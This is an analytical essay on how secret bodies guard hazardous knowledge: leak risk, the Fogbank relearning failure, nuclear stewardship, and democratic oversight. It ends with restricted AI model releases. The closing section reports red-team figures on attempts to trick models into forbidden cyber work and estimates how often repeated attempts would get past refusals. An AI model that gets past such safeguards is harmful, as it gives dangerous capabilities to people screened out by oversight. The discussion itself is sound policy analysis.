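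Dentith also noticed that the people who exposed these secrets had not taken part in them. Edward Snowden, for example, discovered the surveillance while working as a contractor. For custodians, n should therefore count everyone in a position to find out, such as computer administrators and cleaners, and even the custodians may not know that number.

Not all of Hagen's other objections apply to custodians of hazardous knowledge. He notes that some secret-keepers are professionals, which should help a trained body. He also argues that leaks often fail because nobody believes them, citing supposed confessions about President Kennedy's assassination. Custodians of a technique can't rely on disbelief, because anyone with the right equipment can test a leaked technique.

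Grimes's cases were also scandals, exposed by people who thought the public had a right to know. Someone who holds a recipe for a lethal virus has less of that motive to publish it, though he might still sell or misplace it. The true leak rate for custodians could easily be ten times higher or lower than 0.0001 per member per year. Over a century, a group of ten would have a 1 per cent chance of a leak at the lower rate and a 63 per cent chance at the higher.

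The 2016 version of the model also has a technical flaw, because its probability that the secret has leaked eventually falls if the holders die without successors, even though a leak cannot be undone. A later paper by Grimes, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this by adding up the risk over time. The two versions agree when membership stays constant. Both assume that each person's risk of leaking stays the same, but custodians who never saw the danger for themselves might be more careless than the founders.

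### How many custodians?

A larger group is less likely to lose its knowledge and more likely to leak it. The table gives rough numbers for this, assuming a leak rate of 0.0001 and an even chance, every 25 years, that each member fails to train a competent successor. The body loses its knowledge only if all of them fail, and otherwise it returns to full strength.

| Members | Loss within a century | Leak within a century | Either |
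|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 3% | 43% |
| 5 | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| 8 | 2% | 8% | 9% |
| 20 | Negligible | 18% | 18% |
| 50 | Negligible | 39% | 39% |

On these assumptions, the best size is eight members. Even at Grimes's lowest leak rate, the best size is only about 13, because a few extra members make it very unlikely that every member will fail separately.

But real custodians tend to fail together. A budget cut, a war or a bad director can stop all of them from training successors at the same time, and adding colleagues in the same building doesn't reduce that risk. A second body elsewhere would help, but it would also add people who could leak what they know.

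American weapons laboratories have dealt with the problem by keeping a small core inside a larger workforce. According to Mother Jones' *Bomb Tribe* (1995), the country had only a few thousand employees in weapons-related research in 1987, and only a few dozen were central to the work. This limits how many people can give away the most important knowledge, but it also means that a few dozen retirements can remove most of the experience.

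### Relearning Fogbank

Fogbank, a warhead material that the United States had to relearn how to make, shows that an institution can lose a skill without closing. Records were missing, staff had retired, and the agency no longer had most of the equipment. The plant in Tennessee had stopped production in the 1990s, and by 2000 only a pilot line for small test quantities remained.

The agency recognised the danger at the start and made a sensible plan, but GAO found that it failed to carry out any of the plan's three parts properly. The agency planned to build a new plant two years before full production, but the plant opened about a year late. It planned to practise on the pilot line, but that work stopped after 2003, when managers moved the money to other warheads, and resumed only in part. It also planned to develop a substitute that was easier to make, but dropped the idea early because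 it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" did not solve them in time. The $69 million bill included $22 million for the production problems, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

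The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation saw GAO's findings as proof of terrible management rather than missing expertise. A government spokesman also denied that the agency had lost crucial skills, though he told reporters that retaining experienced scientists and training new ones was "an ongoing concern", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. GAO thought better management might have prevented the delay, but it also reported that the agency had lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make the material. Although the agency knew what knowledge it had lost, it did not protect the time and money it needed to recover it.

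### Designers who have never seen a test

Weapons designers lost their most important source of experience when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons. Los Alamos carried out the last American test, an underground explosion called Divider, on 23 September 1992 (Grant, 2021, *Bridging Divider*). Since then the United States has relied on stockpile stewardship, in which the laboratories refurbish existing warheads and judge their condition with computer simulations, laboratory experiments and records of old tests. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* notes that politicians have periodically debated whether this is enough.

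By April 2012, the number of government scientists with experience of weapons testing was in the "mid- to low teens", according to the head of the agency that maintains the warheads. Brannen, who cited the figure in *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking*, reported that all of them would retire within about five years. If tacit knowledge is as important to weapons design as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, the handover was dangerous, because the new generation could not learn from weapons tests as the old one had.

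The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had studied the designers while they were still testing. A former anti-nuclear activist, he moved to Livermore in 1987, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. He spent two years living with laboratory employees, going to their churches and playing on their basketball and baseball teams. In an interview for Caldicott's *Designed for death*, he said that life at the laboratory had revolved around designing and testing weapons, and that some scientists felt bitter about losing that work.

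In *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns*, Gusterson (2005) followed three generations of weapons scientists and called what happened to their field "involution". A body of knowledge can wither in this way because an approach has run its course or because outsiders have restricted it. Both explanations could apply here, since by the 1980s designers were mostly refining weapons that already worked, and the end of testing then removed the experiments that could surprise them.

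*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a paper from Sandia, describes an often heated debate among designers over how best to maintain confidence in the weapons without tests. George Miller, a former director of Livermore, continued the debate in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025), which defends stewardship against a call to resume testing. He argues that tests never certified a weapon on their own, because there were too few to be statistically meaningful and almost no weapon was tested in the way the military would have used it. Certification always rested on expert judgement, he says, and experts now have far better tools. Computers are about ten million times more powerful than they were 30 years ago, and simulations that designers once had to adjust for each test can now match the results for broad categories of warhead.

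The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that critical skills have atrophied and that designers depend too much on simulation. It proposes having inexperienced designers build prototypes to develop their judgement. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since Livermore runs the stewardship programme and the institute wants new warhead programmes.

Miller makes a good case that today's experts understand the old warheads better than the people who designed them. But if certification rests on expert judgement, how experts acquire that judgement matters a great deal, and the newest ones have never had a nuclear test prove theirs wrong. Miller accepts that the method is valid only while changes stay close to designs that earlier generations tested, and says that the programme is just beginning to consider designs that differ from them in some details. That work may make it clearer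 whether the skill has survived.

Keeping designers in practice also creates knowledge that could leak. Physics Today's *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* discusses this concern about stockpile stewardship, which supports broad research, including work on materials under extreme compression. Stopping such research would leave custodians with fewer new secrets to protect, but after a generation fewer people would understand the old ones.

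### Keeping a promise for generations

The political scientists Todd La Porte and Ann Keller named the problem "institutional constancy", meaning that an organisation keeps doing what its founders agreed to do long after they have left. *Assuring institutional constancy* (LaPorte and Keller, 1996) treats this as a growing political requirement for hazardous systems in the United States, and its conditions for constancy cover both the will to keep a commitment and the capacity to do so.

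The will to keep the original agreement depends on a formal goal of honouring its spirit. Leaders have to commit their staff to that goal, and new recruits have to absorb the commitment through the organisation's everyday norms. Regulators and public groups must also keep up pressure from outside, because insiders may find it convenient to let the promise lapse. Capacity requires the technical and administrative means to do the job, and rewards for the people who do it. The organisation also needs money to pass knowledge from one generation of workers to the next, analysts who study the distant effects of present decisions, and a way to notice early signs of failure and correct them.

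The Fogbank programme met most of the conditions, but that was not enough. The people running it had the will to relearn the process and noticed the problem early, but they lacked secure funding for the work, and the warhead's programme manager had no authority over construction of the new plant.

Churches and universities have lasted much longer than any nuclear agency, and people often cite them as models for custodians. They have been very good at replacing their members but less faithful to their founders' aims. Henry VI and Archbishop Chichele founded All Souls College, Oxford, in 1438, partly so that its fellows would pray for the souls of Englishmen killed in the wars with France. The Reformation ended these prayers, but the college kept its buildings, its lands and its practice of electing new fellows, and became a place for research. The Catholic Church condemned lending at interest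 for centuries, but in the nineteenth century it largely stopped troubling Catholics who did it.

These changes helped both institutions survive, and most people would now approve of them. A body guarding nuclear waste could survive the same way, by becoming a respected geological institute that no longer guarded any waste. Because the body still existed, people would wrongly assume that someone was still watching the site.

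The Dutch dike-keepers whom Weinberg admired kept their original purpose, but they had an advantage over custodians of a sealed repository because the sea regularly reminded people what the dikes were for.

Perfect constancy would be undesirable, since a secret can stop being worth keeping. Custodians need to remember their purpose but have enough freedom to change their methods and sometimes to end the secrecy. La Porte and Keller's emphasis on the spirit of an agreement allows for this, but someone still has to decide what that spirit requires after the people who made the agreement have died.

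### Choosing successors

How custodians choose their successors affects which of these failures is most likely.

| Method | Competence | Loyalty | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-optation | Members can judge a candidate's skill | Strong, but to colleagues as much as to the task | Towards the members' shared opinions |
| Outside appointment | Depends on how well the appointer understands the work | Divided between the task and the appointer | With each change of government |
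| Heredity | Long training, but very few candidates | Strong, mainly to the family | Towards the family's own interests |
| Open professional training | Many candidates, whom outsiders can also test | Mainly to the profession | With the profession, in public view |

Co-optation suits secret work because members can pick a successor without explaining the secret to anyone else. But it can remove disagreement quickly. If a body of ten is split six to four and the majority fills every vacancy with someone who agrees with it, the body will be unanimous once the four dissenters have retired. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and afterwards the members will catch few of their mistakes by voting.

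An outside appointer can break up a clique like this, but can also replace experts with friends or leave posts empty. The appointer may also struggle to judge competence, since much of the evidence is secret.

Heredity gives a child many years to learn from a parent, as in the Chamberlen family, but it is difficult to find a suitable heir every time. If each generation has an 80 per cent chance of producing one, the line has an 11 per cent chance of lasting through ten successions. Japanese business families have often adopted capable adults for this reason, which brings heredity closer to co-optation. A family may also put its own income first, as the Chamberlens did.

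Open training gives the best protection against loss, as it did for carpentry at Ise, but teaching everybody a dangerous technique would defeat the purpose of restricting it. Custodians can instead divide the training. Universities can teach physics or virology to thousands of people, and the custodians can recruit from them and teach only the dangerous part in private, roughly as weapons laboratories already do. This keeps the number of people who know the dangerous part fairly small while many others are prepared to learn it, though it relies on enough of them wanting to.

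### Money and boredom

Few able people will take up a career that might lose its funding. During the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, the agency responsible for American warheads sent 80 per cent of its own workforce home without pay, which Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 48* calls unprecedented. Most of its contractors, who run the laboratories and plants, had enough reserves to keep their staff at work. A few weeks' reserves can keep staff paid during a political dispute, but they would do little if the government lost interest in the work.

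An endowment would make custodians less dependent on annual budgets. At a real return of 3 per cent, a body that spends $10 million a year needs about $333 million to pay for itself indefinitely. But someone has to protect the fund. Medieval English donors endowed chantries, foundations whose priests were to pray for the donors' souls for ever, but Parliament dissolved the chantries in 1547 and gave their property to the Crown. If an endowment has even a 0.5 per cent chance of being seized or squandered in any year, its chance of lasting 250 years is about 29 per cent.

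Money does not prevent boredom. Successful guards spend their careers waiting for something that never happens, and most of the alarms they hear are false. If a sensor gives one false alarm a day and a real intruder comes once in 50 years, guards will answer more than 18,000 false alarms for each real one. They will probably respond more slowly to later alarms than they did to the first.

In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, the same Tennessee plant that had lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank. They painted slogans on the outside wall of the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that some cameras had been broken for months and that guards had become used to false alarms.

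Drills can help, especially if the guards don't know when one is coming. For skilled work, it is probably better to do the real job at regular intervals, as the carpenters at Ise do. The weapons agency could have made a small batch of Fogbank every few years, which would have kept some staff in practice and quickly revealed anything they had forgotten. But it would have been hard to persuade managers in the 1990s to pay for a material that nobody needed yet.

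## Who gives custodians authority, and who can overrule them?

Sebeok wanted the atomic priesthood to choose its own members and answer to no government. The best-known argument for trusting such a group is Plato's claim in the *Republic* that philosophers should rule because they alone understand what is good.

In the translation in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), Socrates asks whether a guardian ought to be blind or keen-sighted. He compares a democracy to a ship whose owner is big and strong but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has learned to steer, and they admire whoever is best at persuading the owner to hand it over. They think the real navigator is useless because he studies the stars and the winds.

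Plato knew that guardians might abuse their position, but nobody outside their group could dismiss them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, he would have denied them private families, sharply limited their property and trained them from childhood to love what is good. The law would compel philosophers to rule, and Socrates thinks they would rule well because they would rather be doing something else.

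The comparison with a ship is also incomplete, because knowing how to reach a port does not qualify a navigator to decide which port the passengers should go to, or whether the voyage is worth the risk of drowning.

### Dahl's answer to Plato

Robert Dahl had worried about this problem since the start of the nuclear age. In a 1953 essay that Arms Control Wonk (2016) excerpts, he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy. He returned to the subject in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy Versus Guardianship* (1985). *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture he gave in Chile under military rule, is based on the book.

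Dahl chose nuclear weapons because the case for guardianship seemed strongest there. Few subjects are as complicated, and none could affect as many people. He argued that guardians would deserve their power only if they had moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, by which he meant the will to pursue the public good instead of their own.

Technical knowledge does not supply the moral understanding needed to make decisions about nuclear weapons. Knowing how accurately a missile flies gives an engineer no special insight into whether deterrence justifies risking a nuclear war, which targets are permissible, or whether to retaliate after one's own cities have been destroyed. Dahl suspected that specialised work might even dull a person's moral sense.

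He also doubted that specialists were reliable on practical matters. When American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics relying on common sense predicted trouble. The Soviet Union armed its missiles the same way, and arms control became harder. An officer who had looked after the "Football", the case a president needs to order a nuclear strike, later wrote that no president in his time had known how to open it or received updates on its contents.

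Decisions about risk need both moral and technical judgement. Suppose one strategy carries a 1 per cent chance of a war that would kill everyone in the country, and another carries a 3 per cent chance of a war that would kill a quarter of them. The second strategy is more likely to lead to war but has the lower expected death toll, 0.75 per cent of the population compared with 1 per cent. Experts can estimate these figures but cannot show which gamble people ought to prefer. Dahl cited experiments in which people changed their choice when the same risk was worded differently, with sophisticated subjects doing so as often as naive ones.

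On virtue, he relied on Lord Acton's maxim that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. He added that authoritarian governments worldwide had called themselves guardians of the common good, yet none had found a satisfactory way to select and train guardians or to remove those who turned out badly.

Dahl argued against people who would govern everything, and custodians of a virus have a much narrower job. According to Schaefer (1986), in *Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he accepted that citizens must leave some decisions to people who know more. He objected to crediting those people with better moral judgement, which turns citizens into "political children". His main remedy was better public information. He also defended democracy partly because people learn from their mistakes, but that argument is weaker when a single mistake could release smallpox.

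### Have citizens already lost the decision?

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons have already taken the most important decision away from citizens. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she explains that the American constitution restrained war by requiring Congress to declare it and enough citizens to be willing to fight it. A president can launch nuclear weapons without meeting either requirement. She calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very few people kill a very large number.

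Secrecy makes the loss easy to miss. The magazine lists nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war. At the time, the public knew about only one, the Cuban missile crisis. Scarry says people learned of such incidents 30 or 40 years later, too late for voters to punish anyone for them. She suggests that presidents report each year how often they considered a nuclear option.

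Governments chose some of what Scarry describes and could reverse it. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), points out that a president has only minutes to retaliate before enemy missiles land, but much longer to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. According to an American estimate from 1985, a president would have had two or three days to make that decision if the Soviet Union had attacked Europe, which is enough time for Congress to vote. Van Buuren still concludes that nobody can make nuclear war fully democratic, since it could kill the voters and destroy the institutions that would hold a leader to account.

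The bomb may also get too much blame for concentrating power in the presidency. George Perkovich made this objection to a similar argument by the historian Garry Wills in a 2010 review for the Carnegie Endowment. He thought the memory of Pearl Harbor and the contest with the Soviet Union might have had the same effect without the bomb. *Bomb Control*, in Issues in Science and Technology, faults Scarry for giving little credit to decades of arms control by American scientists and officials, and for apparently not using Dahl's work.

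### Why not treat custodians like central bankers?

Democracies give unelected experts a great deal of power. Few people think voters should set interest rates or certify aircraft, and judges can rule against the government that appointed them. If this is acceptable, a small body of scientists could presumably guard a dangerous virus on the same terms.

Dahl replied that people can take back authority they have delegated. Plato's guardians would have held theirs permanently, so only a revolution could remove them. By this standard, Los Alamos has delegated authority because Congress can change its duties, while Sebeok's proposed commission would have been much closer to Plato's guardians.

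Even if custodians can be dismissed, they still differ from courts, central banks and aviation regulators, because outsiders can see how those institutions perform. Judges normally hear both sides in public and publish their reasons, and a higher court can reverse them. The Bank of England has set British interest rates since 1997, and when inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, its governor must explain why in an open letter. If an aviation regulator does its job badly, aircraft crash, and investigators publish what they find. Voters can therefore notice failures without understanding monetary economics or metal fatigue.

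When custody is secret, voters may have no evidence by which to judge the custodians. If no virus escapes for 30 years, the custodians may have been careful or lucky, or the danger may have been smaller than they claimed. They can also tell any critic that he would agree if he knew what they know, and he has no way to check.

Custodians also decide what counts as dangerous. According to Commentary's *Nation of Secrets by Ted Gup*, about 4,000 employees of five American agencies could declare a document secret, and they created 262,592 secrets in fiscal year 2005. The Atomic Energy Commission used similar power in 1947 to hide human experiments that might have led to lawsuits. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* argues that secrecy around nuclear tests in French Polynesia made it easier to expose thousands of civilians to radiation.

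Insiders who disagree can lose their access. The US Atomic Energy Commission revoked Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, after he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy annulled that decision in 2022, 55 years after he died.

### Public rules for secret contents

One proposed remedy is to make the rules for secrecy public while keeping the dangerous contents secret. A legislature would openly debate what kinds of knowledge custodians may withhold, for what purpose and for how long, without seeing the contents themselves. Drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok and the political theorist Dennis Thompson, van Buuren sets out conditions for this: officials must state the goals and scope of their secrecy, somebody must be able to prevent abuse, and the public must eventually see what was hidden.

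Bok held that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does (quoted by Lee in *Bok*). In *Secrets* (1982), she also warned that secret practices "tend to spread and invite abuse" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). Her distinction between lies and secrets separates withholding a weapon design from inventing a legend about a waste site, the deceit Garfield objected to.

Under a test Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on the mafia. Officers who announced the date would find nobody there, but they can openly defend a general policy of surprise raids. Custodians could likewise announce that they will never publish a method for making smallpox, but they could not announce that they had invented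 a curse to keep people away from nuclear waste, because the curse would stop working.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick disagreed with Kant's view that right acts must be able to withstand publicity. He thought some acts might be right only if they stayed secret, and that this opinion should itself stay among an "enlightened few". He has a point, since even revealing that a secret exists can be dangerous, as it was with the atomic bomb before Hiroshima. American agencies therefore sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such refusals need not fail Kant's test if people can debate the grounds for them and somebody checks how officials use them. That seems better than Sidgwick's approach, which leaves the few to check themselves.

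Public rules are harder to write when the policy itself must stay secret. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation but would never carry it out can't tell its voters so without also telling its enemies. Kant's test is also easy for the powerful to pass, because a ruler whom nobody can resist can announce a cruel rule without making it less effective.

### Can anyone supervise a secret body?

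Even when the rules are good, someone outside the custodial body needs to check that its members follow them. The overseers will have to do much of this in private, which has some advantages. In *The Limits of Transparency* (The American Interest, 2015), Francis Fukuyama argues that too much openness undercuts deliberation, and asks how many reasoned open debates anyone has seen in Congress lately. *Secret Government* proposes that legislators deliberate behind closed doors, provided that participants are chosen by a particular method and there is some outside accountability.

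In 1946 Congress set up a closed committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, had a legal right to full and current information from the Atomic Energy Commission. Its members were well informed, but they also became some of the strongest promoters of nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

Legislators with access to secrets may also be unable to use what they learn. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was wrong, but the Senate's rules kept him from saying so. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden.

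The same committee did better when it investigated how the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had interrogated terrorism suspects. Its staff went through more than six million pages, although CIA employees improperly searched the computers the staff were using. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which contradicted much of what the agency had said about the programme. The programme had ended nearly six years earlier, and the full report is still secret.

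Independent boards have a similar record of good work that came late. In 1994 President Clinton appointed a committee to examine the wartime and post-war plutonium injections and thousands of other radiation experiments. It obtained secret records and published its findings the following year. But the committee was appointed half a century after the first injections, and only after a journalist, Eileen Welsome, had identified some of the patients.

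Another board, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reviewed the collection of Americans' telephone records after Snowden exposed it. In 2014 it reported finding no terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. Such a board's independence depends on the restraint of those who can dismiss its members. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum.

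Courts can also sit in secret. The court that approves surveillance in American national security cases refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. The judges normally heard only from the government, which may explain why they refused so few, though officials may also have prepared their applications carefully.

Expiry dates allow records to be released without anyone demanding it. Since 1995, an American executive order has automatically declassified most secret records of historical value after 25 years unless an agency claims an exemption. Agencies have released hundreds of millions of pages, but they have also repeatedly obtained postponements, and the order does not apply to Restricted Data. Van Buuren cites an average of 57 years for the release of American nuclear documents. In 2006 the historian Matthew Aid discovered that agencies had quietly removed more than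 55,000 pages from the open shelves of the National Archives, including some that the State Department had already published.

A fixed release date suits some records better than others. A method for making a virus may be more dangerous after 25 years, when more people have the equipment to use it. Minutes that show how custodians spent their money or dealt with an accident will usually be harmless by then, and historians need them to judge whether the custodians did their job.

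If all these checks fail, the public depends on an insider to speak up. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, objected to the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1966 and again in 1968. A panel of experts reviewed the study and let it continue. It ended within months of his story reaching the newspapers in 1972. Since 1998, American intelligence staff have had a legal way to take urgent concerns to Congress, but the original law did not protect them from retaliation.

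Whistleblowing about a dangerous technology can spread technical information about it, a risk that Buxtun's disclosure did not carry. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs and an account of his work. Citizens had a good claim to know that their country had a large nuclear arsenal, which the government would not admit. But the photographs also contained technical information, and Vanunu spent 18 years in prison. A protected route to overseers with security clearance would let an employee report a policy without publishing technical details. The overseers would need the power to act, or people like Buxtun would still go to the press.

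### Those who may know and those who may not

None of these checks gives foreigners a say, though a leak could kill them too. In his comment on the nuclear case, Shariati imagined that controls on dangerous knowledge might lead governments to need a "Knowledge Nonproliferation Treaty" to police journals, conferences and sabbaticals. It would soon extend from physics to chemistry and biology, and then perhaps to number theory, which is useful for breaking codes. Humanity would be divided into people who know how to make terrible weapons and people whom they prevent from finding out, which he called a variant of apartheid.

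Shariati mainly objected that the division would not work, because excluded people can produce knowledge themselves. He also expected exclusion to make a country poorer and more aggressive, giving it more reason to want a weapon.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a version of this arrangement among states. It recognises five nuclear-armed countries, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members gave up the bomb. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear power, and all parties promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. India never joined, and one of its ministers condemned "nuclear apartheid". Most countries did join, so an unequal arrangement can win consent when the excluded side gets something in return. The treaty would be easier to defend if the five had done more about disarmament.

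Excluded countries can also withhold something the custodians need. Around early 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing most of its bird flu samples with WHO because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Indonesia had a strong bargaining position because scientists elsewhere were much safer with the samples than without them. In 2011, WHO's members agreed to a new framework under which companies that use the system provide money and a share of their products.

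A division between insiders and outsiders can be just. Only certain people may dispense morphine, and few patients object, because anyone can train as a pharmacist and the sick still get the drug. Custodians of a more dangerous technique can't admit everyone who qualifies, but they can share vaccines, warnings and other benefits with people who aren't allowed to learn it. If they don't, outsiders have good reason to suspect them of protecting an advantage. Critics make the same charge against AI companies that choose who may use their strongest models.

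### People who are not born yet

Custody that lasts for centuries will bind people who never agreed to it. Nobody born in 2300 will have voted for a repository's guardians or for the rule that makes it a crime to reveal their secrets. This is an extreme case of the permanently surrendered authority Dahl described, because the people who surrendered it will have died.

People in 2300 will not have consented to the waste either, and leaving them a hazard with no one to look after it would hardly show more respect for their wishes. This is a good reason to appoint custodians, but it does not justify custodians who cannot be replaced, just as a dying parent who cannot ask a baby's opinion should still choose a guardian whom a court can replace.

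The present generation can also prefer arrangements that its successors can change. This favours withholding knowledge when the danger is uncertain, because successors could not undo its publication. But they can choose whether to publish it only if the public knows that the secret exists. A hidden commission leaves that choice to the few people who happen to be members.

Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that no law should last longer than 19 years without renewal, because by his calculation most of the adults alive when it passed would be dead by then. A legislature could give custodians a charter on the same terms. This would mean 526 renewals in 10,000 years, and sooner or later a legislature would forget or fail to agree. If an expired charter left a store of waste unguarded or released a weapon design, the renewal rule would harm the future citizens it was meant to give a say. It would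 be safer if, when a charter expired, the custodians kept guarding what they already held but lost the power to classify anything new.

### What an accountable body would need

Some of the requirements for an accountable custodial body conflict with secrecy much more than others:

- **A public charter from an elected legislature**, stating what the custodians guard and what they may not do. This conflicts with secrecy only where the existence of the hazard is itself dangerous to reveal.
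- **A published list of what they may withhold, with reasons.** Broad categories are fairly safe, but a detailed list could show a thief what is most worth stealing.
- **Published budgets, accident reports and inspection results.** Custodians may need to remove some technical details, but the rest mostly threatens their reputation.
- **Overseers whom the custodians do not choose**, with a right to see everything. Each one is another person who could leak. At the illustrative rate of one leak per 10,000 years of service, adding 15 overseers to a body of ten raises the risk over a century from about 10 per cent to 22 per cent. The increase is smaller if most of them see only the records of decisions.
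- **Somebody outside who can dismiss the custodians or end the secrecy.** Dismissed custodians take what they know with them, and a release that turns out to be a mistake is permanent.
- **A protected route for complaints.** This is compatible with secrecy while it leads to cleared overseers, but staff also need somewhere to go if the overseers do nothing.
- **A date for renewing the charter and releasing old decisions.** Dangerous methods need a fresh review on that date, because automatic release could defeat the purpose of guarding them.
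- **A right of appeal for outsiders who need access**, such as foreign health workers. This is the most direct conflict, since every successful appeal adds someone to the circle.

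## Who may use the most dangerous AI capabilities, and who decides?

Several AI companies now restrict their most capable models to vetted users, whom they choose themselves. Earlier, developers simply withheld their work or delayed its release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a plausible news story from a short prompt, but published only a small version. According to TheBlaze, OpenAI warned that people could use the full model to mass-produce propaganda. It published larger versions over the next nine months, an approach it called staged release, and released the largest in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, had gone further in 2018 and made its new research private by default, because it feared that its results might help others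 build dangerous systems sooner. By the end of 2020 it was disappointed with its progress on that research, and outsiders had seen too little of the work to say why.

The main question about GPT-2 was whether to publish its parameters, which would let anyone run it. The restricted models of 2026 stay on computers that their developers or cloud partners control, and customers use the models by sending requests. A developer can therefore fulfill a request from one customer that it would refuse from another, which is the basis of trusted access.

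### The restricted releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, almost all without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first. It gave access to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access.

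In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements. It looked for organisations whose failure would be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those added.

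The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, and checking and repairing them had become the slow part, which limits the value of the head start. Anthropic's rules had also made it hard for partners to warn anyone else. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed them in May so that partners could share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, on 16 April. It was much better than OpenAI's public models at chemistry and biology tasks and at designing experiments. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site that carried a TIME report on the launch, says OpenAI gave access only to organisations with strict internal controls against misuse. OpenAI explained that vetting let it give capable systems to trusted users sooner, but it did not make clear why this model needed the restriction.

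The evidence for restricting a biology model is weaker than for a hacking model. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA, told TIME that a hacking model is easy to test because testers can see whether it breaks into existing systems. Biological research takes longer and has many more steps. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, added that people are known to carry out cyberattacks, but there is no comparable record of biological attacks. A developer could get such a record only after attacks had happened, so some restriction on weak evidence is reasonable, but it ought to be easier to reverse than one backed by stronger evidence.

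In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but withheld part of what it could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's risk framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal. In expert tests, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

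Ordinary users cannot get Astra to write working demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would have Astra's full cyber capabilities at first. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through a vetting programme called Daybreak Blue. It also runs Daybreak Red, for people authorised to test systems by attacking them. In November it gave selected members of that group GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to search for flaws. By default, OpenAI accepts automated requests to this model only from approved networks. Riley (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that Google also gave its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to vetted defenders first.

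### One model in two versions

Anthropic also stopped withholding whole models. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that passed risky cyber and biology requests to a weaker model, and offered Mythos 5 to vetted users. By November both had reached version 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as the same underlying model, so vetted users are paying for fewer refusals.

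This makes the safeguards part of the custody. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while its predecessor refused 59 per cent. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one would get past Astra's refusals 59 per cent of the time. The true chance should be lower because OpenAI has other filters behind the refusals and treats suspicious accounts more strictly, but the public version of a dangerous model is safe only while these safeguards work.

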